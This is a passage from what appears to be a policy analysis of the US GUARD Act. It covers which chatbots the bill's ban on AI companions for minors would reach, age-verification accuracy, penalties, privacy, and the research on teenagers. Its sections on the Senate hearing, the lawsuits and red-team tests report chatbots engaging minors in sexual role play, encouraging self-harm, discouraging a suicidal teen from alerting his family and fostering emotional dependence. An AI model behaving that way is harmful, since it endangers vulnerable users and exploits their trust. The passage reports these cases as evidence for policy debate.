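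The bill's text therefore gives EFF's example some support, but only for service bots that can go beyond their purpose, and only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, one condolence in a conversation about a refund is not a sustained interaction. A shop or airline can also solve the problem more easily than most makers by keeping its bot on topic, because few customers would miss being able to discuss other subjects with it.

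### AI search

Google's AI Overviews are short summaries that appear above ordinary search results. They meet the basic conditions for an AI chatbot, but they don't present a character or express affection. An overview that summarizes advice on coping with a breakup answers a question about emotions, but it doesn't simulate an exchange with the reader.

AI Overviews are therefore outside the ban under the narrow reading and very probably under the broad one, but Google would still have to give the notices.

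The position is less secure when search becomes a conversation. Google's AI Mode takes follow-up questions, and ChatGPT can use its memory to improve a web search, for example by remembering that a user is vegetarian when she looks for a restaurant. That use of memory doesn't simulate a relationship. But if she types that she has stopped eating because she feels worthless, and the search tool responds with concern and asks her to say more, it is behaving like a general-purpose assistant and raises the same questions.

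### What a maker could change

A company worried that its product meets the definition could remove features for all users. This is the only approach that avoids both the ban and the age checks, but it works only if the company removes the right feature. Without a persona, the product no longer meets B, but it could still meet A2. Removing memory makes a sustained relationship less likely, but doesn't help under the broad reading, where a single conversation may be enough.

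An assistant could work without memory, as ChatGPT does in temporary chats, which by default use no memories or custom instructions and add nothing to memory. A less drastic design could keep useful facts and discard what users confide. ChatGPT already lets users confine memory to one project, so that what they write there doesn't influence chats elsewhere. A tutor's maker could similarly have the software remember which equations a student got wrong, but not store personal details such as her crying over them.

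On the broad reading, the most effective change would be for the maker to answer every emotional disclosure with only information and referrals. The maker would then have to accept giving colder answers to frightened teenagers and to all adults.

The company could instead put the companion features behind an age check. Everyone would get a plain assistant, and only verified adults could turn on personas, romantic role-play or a memory for personal matters. OpenAI's teenage settings are a partial model. In December 2025 it was introducing software to estimate users' ages, and it planned to give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it couldn't judge with confidence. The GUARD Act would go further for companions by requiring a company to establish that a user is an adult before making those features available.

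This approach fails if the plain version is itself a companion. For instance, OpenAI's principles for teenagers call for care with romantic role-play, which is not the same as refusing it, and they describe how OpenAI intends the model to behave rather than how it always will. A company would need to test the version it gives to minors against each part of the definition.

Excluding all minors simplifies compliance less than a company might expect. The maker of a companion must still verify every adult user's age, and the bill doesn't require makers of other products to exclude anyone. Exclusion is mainly attractive because a company that has already verified its users' ages faces less legal risk if a court later decides its product is a companion.

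EFF expects smaller developers in particular to block young users, switch off conversational features or abandon some products. Coleman predicts that developers will filter more than the bill requires because they can't perfectly control what a language model writes. Both predictions are plausible for general-purpose assistants and tutors, whose status is uncertain, but less so for a shop's returns bot, which can rely on the exception.

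### Results by product

| Product | What decides the case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Whether an emotional interaction must be sustained | Probably not a companion | Probably a companion |
| Snapchat's My AI | "Social entity", and whether it acts like a friend | Uncertain | Companion |
| Khanmigo | Simulated relationship; "end consumers" if a school provides it | Probably not a companion | Possibly a companion |
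| Tutor with a lasting, affectionate persona | B, and a relationship like a teacher's | Probably a companion | Companion |
| Wysa, if staff wrote every reply | "Not fully predetermined" | Not an AI chatbot | Not an AI chatbot |
| Wysa, if a language model writes replies | A2 | Probably a companion | Companion |
| Grem, if it acts as a child's friend | B | Companion | Companion |
| Storyteller with a character who befriends the child | B | Companion | Companion |
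| Storyteller with an unnamed narrator | Relationship "with the user" | Not a companion | Probably not a companion |
| Friendly AI characters in *Where Winds Meet* | Relationship "with the user" | Uncertain | Probably a companion |
| Alexa+ | Whether an emotional interaction must be sustained | Probably not a companion | Probably a companion |
| Fin, limited to a shop's orders and returns | Exception for narrow tools | Not an AI chatbot | Not an AI chatbot |
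| Service bot that can discuss other topics | Whether brief sympathy is enough | Probably not a companion | Possibly a companion |
| Google's AI Overviews | Simulated relationship or emotional interaction | Not a companion | Very probably not a companion |

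## Checking ages, shutting minors out, and the penalties for failure

Companies that offer AI companions would have 180 days to prepare after the GUARD Act became law. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the duties would begin on 29 June 2027.

Under the U.S. Senate's reported text, the company must require users to have accounts. It must freeze existing accounts until it has verified that their holders are adults, check new users' ages, and repeat the checks periodically. The text leaves several practical details open.

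The bill doesn't define "freeze". It doesn't order companies to delete anything, so a 17-year-old's conversations could still be there when she turns 18 and passes the check. It's unclear whether she could download them before then, because opening old conversations might count as "accessing" the companion.

A company probably doesn't have to wait for the effective date to start checking ages. The bill requires proof of adulthood to unfreeze an account, but it doesn't require the user to supply that proof after the freeze. A company could therefore check its customers in the months before and restore their accounts on the day it freezes them. Otherwise, a popular service would have to check millions of people at once while their accounts were frozen.

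Repeating the age check can catch earlier mistakes and accounts that have passed from an adult to a minor, such as a younger brother. The bill doesn't say how often to do this, so a company could reasonably repeat the check once a year unless the Attorney General issued a regulation setting the interval.

Besides having no route for parental consent, the bill makes no exception for a 17-year-old who has left home or started university.

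### What counts as proof of age

Any method must be able to show "with reasonable certainty" whether a user is an adult, either alone or in combination with other methods. The bill gives five examples:

| Method | What the bill requires | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A government-issued document that can establish adulthood, or other identification backed by authentic documents | A student card with nothing to back it up |
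| Bank or card account | Age information that the bank took from verified identification | A card number without any age information |
| Operating system account | Age information that the provider took from verified identification | A birth date that someone typed in while setting up a phone |
| App-store account | Age information that came from identification given to the store or the operating system provider | An age that a parent entered without showing a document |
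| Any other commercially reasonable method | An ability to determine whether the user is an adult | A method too unreliable to give reasonable certainty |

The bank, operating system and app-store methods all depend on a document the user has already shown to someone else. They save the user from showing it again but don't help people who have never had one. A credit card number is weak evidence by itself, because many parents give their teenagers a card on the family account.

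Under the bill, a company can't rely solely on a birth date or a user's claim to be an adult, although it may ask for either as part of a fuller check. It also can't assume a user is an adult because he or she shares an internet address, device or similar technical marker with an adult. If a mother passes the check on the family laptop, her son still has to prove his own age.

Account-based proof could weaken that second rule in practice. If a girl opens a companion app on her father's tablet, where he has a verified app-store account, the app may receive his age instead of hers. The bill refers to information from "the user's account", so his account doesn't prove her age, but the company may be unable to tell which of them is using the tablet.

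### Users whose age is unknown

The ban in Section 6 applies if the age verification process "determines that an individual is a minor". That alone would not keep out people whose age the process failed to establish, but Section 5 does. The company must keep an existing account frozen until it has verified that the holder is an adult, and must require the same proof for a new account. An adult who refuses to prove their age is therefore shut out as well.

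If a company's age check identifies a user as a minor, Section 6 requires the company to keep that user out of all its companion apps. The company must also remove a minor who passed the first check if a later one identifies her.

The word "determines" leaves a gap when a company learns someone's age outside its verification process. A girl might pass the check with her older sister's driver's license and then tell the chatbot about her fourteenth birthday party. The process has classified her as an adult, so section 6 doesn't literally require the company to act. Government lawyers could argue that a process ignoring such evidence no longer gives reasonable certainty, so a cautious company would check her age again.

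The bill also offers only two classifications, adult and minor, but some age checks are inconclusive. A face-scanning system may estimate that a woman is 21 but be too imprecise to rule out 17. It would be sensible for the company to treat her check as unfinished and ask for other proof of age. Classifying her as a minor would shut her out of every companion the company offers, and the bill gives her no right to appeal.

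### Would a face scan qualify?

Facial age estimation uses software to guess a person's age from a photograph. The bill doesn't mention it, so a company would have to defend it as a "commercially reasonable method".

The committee's changes help that defense. The introduced text required any method other than government identification to work "reliably and accurately". The reported text drops those words and allows companies to combine methods. But the four methods the bill names all rely on verified identification, and a court might expect any alternative to be about as dependable. Every method must also provide reasonable certainty, which the bill doesn't define as a percentage.

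The best public accuracy figures for facial age estimation come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested algorithms on about eleven million official photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Their August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. On the immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, their average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

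Even the smallest of those errors is too large to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, so operators add a safety margin. Under a policy called Challenge 25, the system accepts people who appear to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for other proof. Under this policy, an algorithm from Regula, one of the best in the test, wrongly accepted 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. The weakest algorithm accepted 24.6% and 52.2%. A court could find that only some face-scanning systems give reasonable certainty.

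Later results show further progress, but errors near the age cutoff remain. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-checking company, had an average error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the results of 15 May 2026, the lowest rate of wrongly accepting people under Challenge 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. The article doesn't name the age group, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

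Error rates also differ widely between groups. In the 2025 results, Yoti's algorithm wrongly accepted 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 under Challenge 25, but only 0.8% of boys. Regula's accepted about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and almost no boys of the same age born in Eastern Europe. A service could meet its overall target and still let in far more minors from one group than from another.

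Official photographs are an easier test for the algorithms than pictures taken in a teenager's bedroom. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effect of makeup, disguises or attempts to fool the camera, but they did run the algorithms on a one-minute video of one of the researchers. The age estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and they tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. If a company allowed unlimited attempts, a 17-year-old would have many chances to get an estimate of 25.

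A face scan probably qualifies if the company uses a strong algorithm, sets the threshold well above 18, limits repeated attempts and asks anyone who falls below the threshold for stronger proof. A system that admits anyone who appears to be 18 would be much harder to defend.

### Would age prediction qualify?

OpenAI began introducing a different method, age prediction, on ChatGPT in January 2026. It estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from how the person uses it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user has given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

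Users the model classifies as minors keep their accounts, but OpenAI moves them to a version with stronger safeguards, which it announced in August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. An adult moved by mistake can return to the ordinary version by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside age-checking company, although OpenAI says this option isn't available to every account.

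OpenAI's explanations include no error rate. The best available figure is that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder puts the number of underage weekly users at about 100 million, so the system would misclassify about 12 million minors if that rate held for all of them. The 12% figure comes from OpenAI's planning for an "adult mode" with erotic content, which the company later postponed, and the system may have improved since then.

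Adults mistaken for minors have also complained. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version of ChatGPT and resented having to hand over more personal details to get out. Neither OpenAI nor the press reports give a figure for how many adults this affects.

Age prediction alone would probably not satisfy the GUARD Act. The bill requires a company to verify new users' ages when they create their accounts, before there is any behavior to analyze. Meta's software for finding teenagers among self-declared adults resembles OpenAI's, so it has the same weakness. Existing accounts do have a history to analyze, but a system that mistakes about one minor in eight for an adult would be unlikely to meet the standard of reasonable certainty.

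Age prediction could still help with the periodic checks. A company could watch for signs that an account has passed to a child and then ask for a document or a face scan. OpenAI, however, currently stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it. If ChatGPT counted as a companion, OpenAI would have to check those users again from time to time.

### What happens to a million accounts

Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors. Its check wrongly passes 5% of the minors and wrongly fails 3% of the adults:

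```
Minors admitted   = 100,000 × 5% =  5,000
Adults locked out = 900,000 × 3% = 27,000
```

The service has nine times as many adults as minors, so the check locks out more than five adults for every minor it admits, even though it misclassifies a smaller share of adults than of minors. Of the 122,000 people it locks out, 22% are adults.

The table below repeats the calculation with real error rates from Hanaoka and colleagues. It assumes 25,000 minors at each age from 14 to 17, and adults spread evenly between 18 and 71. It counts all adults stopped by the face scan, including any who later get in by offering other proof of age.

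| Check | Minors admitted | Adults stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rates of 5% and 3% | 5,000 | 27,000 |
| Regula, threshold of 25 | 1,025 | 113,400 |
| Regula, threshold of 28 | 250 | 171,000 |
| Yoti, threshold of 25 | 3,325 | 82,800 |
| Yoti, threshold of 28 | 925 | 136,800 |
| Weakest algorithm, threshold of 25 | 38,700 | 43,200 |
| ChatGPT's age prediction, at the reported 12% | 12,000 | Unknown |

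With a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm admits about a fifth as many minors as the invented check but stops more than four times as many adults. Raising the threshold to 28 keeps out another 775 minors and stops another 57,600 adults. (NIST also publishes a single weighted figure for Regula's algorithm at a threshold of 25, which is only 0.3%. It takes account of how likely people of each age are to attempt the check, so it isn't simply the share of minors who get through.)

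Most of the adults whom the scan stops are under the threshold of 25, so it would stop them even if it estimated every age correctly. Ages 18 to 24 make up seven of the 54 ages in the calculation, or 13%. Regula's algorithm stopped 12.6% of adults overall but about 96% of 18-year-olds, so a companion app popular with students would send a much larger share of its adult users for a second check than the table suggests.

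The number of people the service locks out depends on the second check. If one in ten of the 113,400 adults had no suitable document or refused to show it, 11,340 would lose access. Minors could also try the second check. If 1% of those stopped by Regula's algorithm got through with a borrowed license, 990 more minors would enter, nearly doubling the total, and a better face scan would not keep them out.

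ITIF lists age verification among the ineffective measures that lawmakers have carried over from social media. The NIST figures don't support that description for the best face-scanning systems, which stopped about 99% of 14- to 17-year-olds when the age threshold was set at 25. But the people in those photographs weren't trying to get past an age check, and the teenagers most attached to a companion chatbot would have the strongest reason to try.

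### Who could sue

Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, which would run up to $250,000 for each violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court for restitution or an order forcing the company to comply. The government would have to prove knowledge or recklessness for the bill's criminal offenses, but it could win civil penalties without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law. A company that honestly concluded its assistant wasn't a companion would still be liable if a court disagreed, though its good faith could persuade a judge to set a low penalty.

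State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, in federal or state court, but only for an injunction. A company that disobeys such an order risks fines for contempt of court. A state could act even if the federal government chose not to.

The bill gives parents and users no right to sue. Federal courts rarely infer such a right when Congress has not written one, particularly in a statute that names other enforcers. A family whose child was harmed would have to sue under state law, which the bill leaves in place if it is at least as protective. The family could still cite a company's failure to check ages as evidence of carelessness.

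### Is each admitted minor a separate violation?

In the invented example, 5,000 minors got through. At $250,000 per minor, the maximum penalty would be $1.25 billion. Whether the government could seek that much depends on what the company did wrong.

If the company used an adequate process, there may be no violation. Section 6 applies only to users whom the process identifies as minors, and the process identified these 5,000 as adults. Section 5 requires reasonable certainty, which allows for some mistakes. No method on the bill's list is perfect, so the bill would make little sense if every mistake were illegal.

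The company's position is much worse if its process was inadequate, for instance because it asked only for a birth date. It then violated the Act by restoring accounts without a proper check, whether they belonged to adults or minors. The company in the example restored 878,000 accounts, so at a maximum of $250,000 per violation, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $219.5 billion. The company could argue that it committed only one violation because it made one bad decision about its process.

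The text gives more support to counting violations by account. It imposes the duty to freeze and verify "with respect to each user account", so each unchecked account looks like a separate failure. The bill's "Separate violations" provision is circular ("Each violation described in paragraph (1) shall be considered a separate violation") and doesn't explain whether a violation is an account, a user, a day or a decision.

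A high count of violations doesn't necessarily lead to an enormous penalty, because $250,000 is a maximum and the bill sets no minimum. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings as a separate violation of a government order. It upheld a total penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would also make a sum like $219.5 billion hard to impose.

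Individual minors' access matters most when the company's own records are evidence against it. If the company's age check classified 40 users as minors and the company gave them access anyway, each case would be a clear violation of section 6, and the maximum combined penalty would be $10 million. A company's claim of reasonable certainty would also be much weaker if there were evidence that it knew its check passed one minor in eight and kept using it.

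This way of counting gives companies an incentive to check ages strictly. A company that wrongly rejects adults loses customers but pays no penalty under the bill, while one whose check is too weak could owe a penalty for every account.

### Privacy and data breaches

Before the markup, NetChoice argued that the bill would make AI companies store sensitive documents in "honeypots" for criminals, according to Roll Call. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at one of its contractors may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

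The bill limits how companies, and the outside firms that check ages for them, handle personal data. They may collect only what is "minimally necessary" to verify adulthood or comply with the Act. They must protect the data against unauthorized access, encrypt it in transmission and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. They may not sell or share it. Since these rules are in section 5, breaking them could bring the same civil penalties as failing to check ages.

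NetChoice was therefore wrong to suggest that companies would have to keep the documents. A company could look at a driver's license, record that the holder is an adult and delete the image. Persona, which checks ages for ChatGPT, deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days, according to OpenAI. A thief who broke in would find about a week's worth of documents instead of several years' worth. That could still be a large number just after the law took effect, when millions of adults might be trying to unfreeze their accounts.

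The limit on how long companies may keep data is looser than it looks. They may hold it for as long as they reasonably need it to "maintain compliance with this Act", and the federal government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a cautious company might want to keep copies of licenses as evidence for that whole period. The better reading is that a record of the check is enough, because the company may collect only what is minimally necessary. A fixed deadline for deletion would have settled the question.

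The ban on sharing also needs interpretation. Taken literally, it would stop an outside firm from telling its client whether a user had passed the age check, even though the bill expressly allows companies to hire such firms. A court would surely let the firm report the result, but it might not let the firm send anything more. Persona, for example, sends OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction, when under the GUARD Act it would usually be enough to report that the user is an adult.

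These data security rules don't help the millions of Americans who, EFF points out, lack current government identification, an account at a major bank or steady access to digital identity systems. A face scan could help those who look old enough get access. It could also partly answer EFF's complaint that the permitted methods are tied to a person's real identity, because software can estimate age from a face without identifying the person or storing the picture. But the bill names identity documents and doesn't name face scans, so a company worried about penalties may prefer documents.

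Age prediction does not require documents, but it intrudes on privacy in another way, because the company must analyze when people use a chatbot and what they discuss. ChatGPT users who object can ask to verify their age through Persona instead, if that option is available to them. This replaces continuing analysis of their behavior with one disclosure of a face or an identity document.

The bill's data rules also protect only the information that companies use to check ages, not the conversations themselves, which on a companion app may include a user's sexual interests, illnesses or marital troubles. Because the bill requires users to have an account, any of those conversations could be linked to one. If the company also kept the name from the user's driver's license, a single breach could expose the name and the conversations together. Senator Padilla's offer to fine-tune the age-verification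 section would give the committee a chance to close that gap, for example by requiring companies to store proof of age separately from conversations.

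## What is known about teenagers and AI companions

The campaign for the ban began with families whose children died or were badly hurt. Their accounts show in detail what some chatbots wrote to some teenagers, but not how often this happens or how much the chatbots contributed to the harm. Most experiments that could help answer those questions have recruited only adults.

### The hearing of September 2025

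Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on chatbots on 16 September 2025, six weeks before he introduced the bill. Three parents testified under oath, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

Megan Garcia described the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. She said they engaged him in sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to seek help from a human. Minutes before he died, it urged him to "come home" to it.

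A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months he was having daily panic attacks and had lost 20 pounds. She later found conversations in which chatbots encouraged him to injure himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. At the time of the hearing he was living in a residential treatment center.

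Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, used ChatGPT, which his parents considered a study tool. Raine said it became Adam's confidant within a few months, called itself his friend and discouraged him from leaving a sign of his suicide plans where his family might see it. By Raine's count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam did.

Doe and Raine had read their sons' conversations, so their testimony is good evidence of what the chatbots wrote. It is weaker evidence of what caused the boys' decline, because the problems that put a teenager at risk may also lead him to use a chatbot. No witness challenged the accounts, either. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and none appeared.

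Two months later, in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures.

### What has happened to the lawsuits

No court has found after a trial that a chatbot caused any of these injuries. Garcia's case came closest, since the judge let most of it go forward. But in January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). The court documents didn't disclose the terms. The settlements cover five cases in all, according to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News.

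A settlement isn't a finding of fault, and it keeps evidence from coming out at a trial. Garcia told the senators that she had never seen her son's final messages, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

Character.AI's bankruptcy provides little evidence about fault either. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but didn't indicate how much the families' lawsuits had cost it.

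The ChatGPT suits are still in progress. California's courts have brought many of them together before the San Francisco Superior Court, where the plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The order did not decide whether the claims are true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs' motion described eight suits, only two of which concerned minors. The other six concerned adults, whom a ban for minors would not have covered.

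More suits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week. The states mainly claim that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe, but they also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

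In a newer case, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued Chromebook, drew her into an obsession and "coached" a suicide plan (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

| Child | Product | Type | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI | Companion | Settled, terms undisclosed |
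| Jane Doe's son | Character.AI | Companion | Probably among the settled Texas suits |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | Companion | Probably among the settled Colorado suits |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | General-purpose assistant | Pending |
| The Lacey case, 17 | ChatGPT | General-purpose assistant | Pending |
| Unnamed here, 15 | ChatGPT | General-purpose assistant | Filed October 2026 |
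| North Carolina girl, 13 | Gemini | General-purpose assistant | Moved to federal court in California |

The ban clearly covers only the first three cases. Adam's conversations, as his father described them, look like companionship on any reading of the bill, because they lasted months and ChatGPT expressed attachment to him. But the ban would cover ChatGPT only if a court found such conversations typical enough of the product. The Gemini case has a further obstacle, because a school provided the chatbot. The bill's criminal provision on suicide fits both cases better.

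The companies have also changed their products since then. Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chat, and OpenAI has built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. So the cases are better evidence of what companies released when no law stopped them than of what a teenager would encounter today.

### How many teenagers use companions?

In April and May 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About half of those surveyed used one at least a few times a month. The 72% figure is the one that supporters of the ban quote most often.

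Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media overstated the result when he told the hearing that three in four teenagers "are already using AI companions". The 72% behind that claim includes teenagers who tried one once and never went back.

The definition was also broad. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters and excluded tools that only help with homework or answer questions, but it allowed general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them for personal conversation. A respondent who had once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend could reasonably have reported using a companion.

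The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* and found that 64% used chatbots of any kind. That is lower than Common Sense Media's figure for companions alone, even though companions are only one kind of chatbot. Some of the gap exists because Pew counted teenagers who use chatbots, while Common Sense Media counted those who have ever used a companion. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the rest.

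Pew also found that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. The bankruptcy sale provides a rough check on the Character.AI figure. More than 2 million of the company's US accounts belong to minors, and the country has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17, or about one account for every ten teenagers, though some accounts are surely inactive.

In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew reported that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, compared with 54% for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's figure for social use was higher. About a third of teenagers had used companions for friendship, emotional support, role play, romance or practicing conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Minors’ Access to AI ‘Companions’* (2025).

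About a third of companion users also said they had discussed something important with an AI instead of a person, and a similar share had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Each group is about a quarter of all teenagers.

Two other surveys asked about support and friendship more directly:

- McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found the advice helpful. The sample includes adults, who used chatbots this way more than the younger respondents did.
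- Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 in 2025. Among those who used chatbots, 35% said it felt like talking to a friend, and among vulnerable children the share was 50%.

Between one in ten and one in three American teenagers seem to use chatbots in ways that resemble companionship, depending on how the question is worded. Only about one in ten uses Character.AI, the best-known companion app. A ban that covers only products like it will miss most of this use, but extending the ban to ChatGPT will also stop many teenagers from using it for homework.

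### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers have tested chatbots by posing as teenagers and raising dangerous subjects. Common Sense Media did this with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine. Torney told the senators that when test users posing as 14-year-olds made obvious references to suicide, Meta AI offered appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. In one exchange it proposed that they die together. It also drew on its memory of earlier conversations to bring up eating disorders and suicide plans without being asked.

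Meta AI is a general-purpose assistant, so these failures don't by themselves justify a ban on companions. A test of Character.AI is more relevant. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, adults using children's accounts talked with Character.AI's characters for 50 hours. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation.

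*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenage emergencies. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companions. This supports treating companions as a separate and more dangerous category, at least for a teenager in crisis.

General-purpose assistants can still give teenagers harmful answers. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses harmful. Its researchers chose prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, so the percentage does not show how often ChatGPT gives harmful responses in ordinary use.

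All four tests show what a product can do when a determined adult pushes it, but not how often real teenagers get the same answers or what happens to them afterward. Several of the organizations also campaign for restrictions. Torney's group asked Congress at the same hearing to limit companions for under-18s.

More independent testing would help, but companies' terms of service make it legally risky, as Torney told Senator Coons in *Questions for the Record* (2025).

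### What experiments have found

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the sponsors' theory directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They created versions of a language model with more or less relationship-seeking behavior, randomly assigned people to different versions, and followed the participants for four weeks. Over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed more signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A month of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health.

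This supports the claim that attachment to a chatbot can grow without benefiting the user, but it doesn't show that the attachment did harm. The moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so a warm general-purpose assistant could be as much of a concern as an openly romantic character.

In another four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different topics of conversation. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether using none would have been better.

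*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among Character.AI users. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and people with few friends were more likely to use it that way. Again, it is unclear whether this use lowers well-being or whether people with lower well-being are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

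Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They measured relief over minutes or days, so their findings don't rule out a worse result over months.

Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that uses a language model, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, much more than in the group that waited for treatment. However, clinical staff monitored the conversations, which no one does for an ordinary companion app.

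Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed students who used Replika, and 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*). Like the parents' testimony, these are personal accounts without a comparison group, so both deserve some weight if either does.

All six of these studies recruited adults. Two others studied younger people. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed adolescents two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was a machine. The adolescents more often preferred the friendly version, although they thought both were equally helpful. Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety. Because the adolescents read transcripts instead of using a chatbot, the experiment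 shows who finds such a chatbot attractive but doesn't measure how using one affects them.

*AI Technology panic* (Huang et al., 2024) surveyed Chinese adolescents twice. Poor mental health at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health later. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots cause poor mental health, although the survey asked about AI in general, not companions.

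| Study | Participants | Minors? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,532 | No | Four weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | No | Four weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 | No | One survey, with some chat records |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Several samples | No | Up to a week |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | No | Four weeks, then a follow-up |
| Maples and colleagues | 1,006 students | No | One survey |
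| Kim and colleagues | 284 pairs of parent and child aged 11 to 15 | Yes | One session |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 | Yes | Two surveys |

None of these studies assigned minors to use a companion, or to go without one, for several weeks. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically if the researchers suspected serious harm. Trials this size are also too small to detect effects on very rare outcomes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That would be one or two people in a trial of 1,000, but it was 1.2 million people a week across all of ChatGPT's users, including adults. With that many people at risk, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT never made anyone worse.

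### Is attachment itself the danger?

The case for banning AI companions for minors depends on the claim that the relationship is harmful even when every message is acceptable. If the only problem were that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm or sexual role play, Congress could require better filters and still let teenagers use companions.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) separates three problems with AI companions: they lack guardrails, companies design them to create emotional dependence, and they may disrupt children's social development. Filters address only the lack of guardrails.

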